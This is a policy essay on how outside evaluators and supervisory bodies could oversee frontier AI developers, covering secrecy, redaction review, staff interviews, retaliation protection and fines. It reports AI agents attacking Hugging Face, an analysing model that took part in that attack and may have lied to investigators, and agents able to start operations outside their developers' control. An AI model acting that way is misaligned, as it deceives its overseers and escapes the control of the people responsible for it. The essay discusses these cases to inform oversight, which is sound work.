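They needed the model because three people could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The AI agents that did most of the reading made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the activity. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

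Using another company's model would avoid having a model analyse an attack it took part in, but it would mean sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor. An open model run on the evaluators' own computers would solve both problems if it were good enough. A supervisory body would benefit from having such a system ready before it needs one, along with people who can tell when its summaries are wrong.

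People with the necessary expertise are scarce outside the companies, and even the European Commission's AI Office has contracted METR, a nonprofit, for advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The contract makes sense, but it means the regulator with the strongest legal powers gets some of its expertise from an organization to which the companies can deny access.

### The case for secrecy

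Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system can help the next attacker, and information about training methods or computing power can help a rival. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were also worried that evaluators would carry secrets between laboratories. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

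Evaluators are also a target. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers had run a sustained campaign against it in May, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick METR's staff into giving up their credentials. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An official body with access to every developer's unreleased models would attract more capable attackers, including foreign intelligence services.

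Good security can reduce this danger. METR (2026) requires physical security keys or similar logins, restricts most services to approved devices, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Working on the developer's premises and computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, should also leave less to steal elsewhere. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and keep confidential any findings that could help someone exploit a flaw.

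Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones that explain the danger. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, removed some details of how the main model in the Hugging Face attack was trained and used. It may have been right to do so, but readers who want to know why the model behaved as it did would start with its training.

A partial answer is to let an outsider read the full text and judge what was left out of the public version. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and assessed whether the redactions, and Anthropic's public reasons for them, were justified. A council whose members include rivals could use the same method. American and Chinese delegates, for example, could receive the evaluators' conclusions and a statement of what the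 evaluators had withheld and why, without seeing each other's training methods. The members would depend on the evaluators, but that is better than depending on the developer, especially if both governments have accepted the evaluators beforehand.

Evaluators should also be able to publish their disagreement with a developer. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published a review stating that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR criticized the argument, and the risk may still have been low. But a council member who had read only Anthropic's report would not have known that the argument was open to dispute.

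### Employees who speak up and companies that refuse

Many problems first become known because an employee mentions them. The Hugging Face investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. The companies had discussed having an employee watch the evaluators at work, which would make such interviews pointless, because a researcher with doubts about a release is unlikely to voice them in front of a colleague who is there to protect company secrets.

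California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. The law was written for employees, but an outside evaluator has more to fear from losing access than from losing a job. More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have called in a public letter for protection from retaliation as a minimum condition of outside evaluation. A contract could provide some protection by fixing the evaluators' term and requiring the developer to publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early.

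Publicity alone has not always been enough. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The report found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside their developers' control, and METR expected such operations to become harder to stop within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had helped produce this public warning, but METR had no power to make the company change its tests.

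A fine gives a warning more weight, but it can be too small to deter a developer. Suppose a developer expects an honest evaluation to delay a model that would bring in 10% of its yearly turnover. If the maximum fine for refusing is 3% of turnover, paying it is cheaper. The AI Act also gives the Commission a stronger remedy, the power to require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A supervisory body could have a milder power to treat a refusal as a failed test and keep the model in the laboratory until the developer cooperates. Neither remedy would stop a dangerous test inside the laboratory. In 2026, the company running such a test usually held the authority to stop it.
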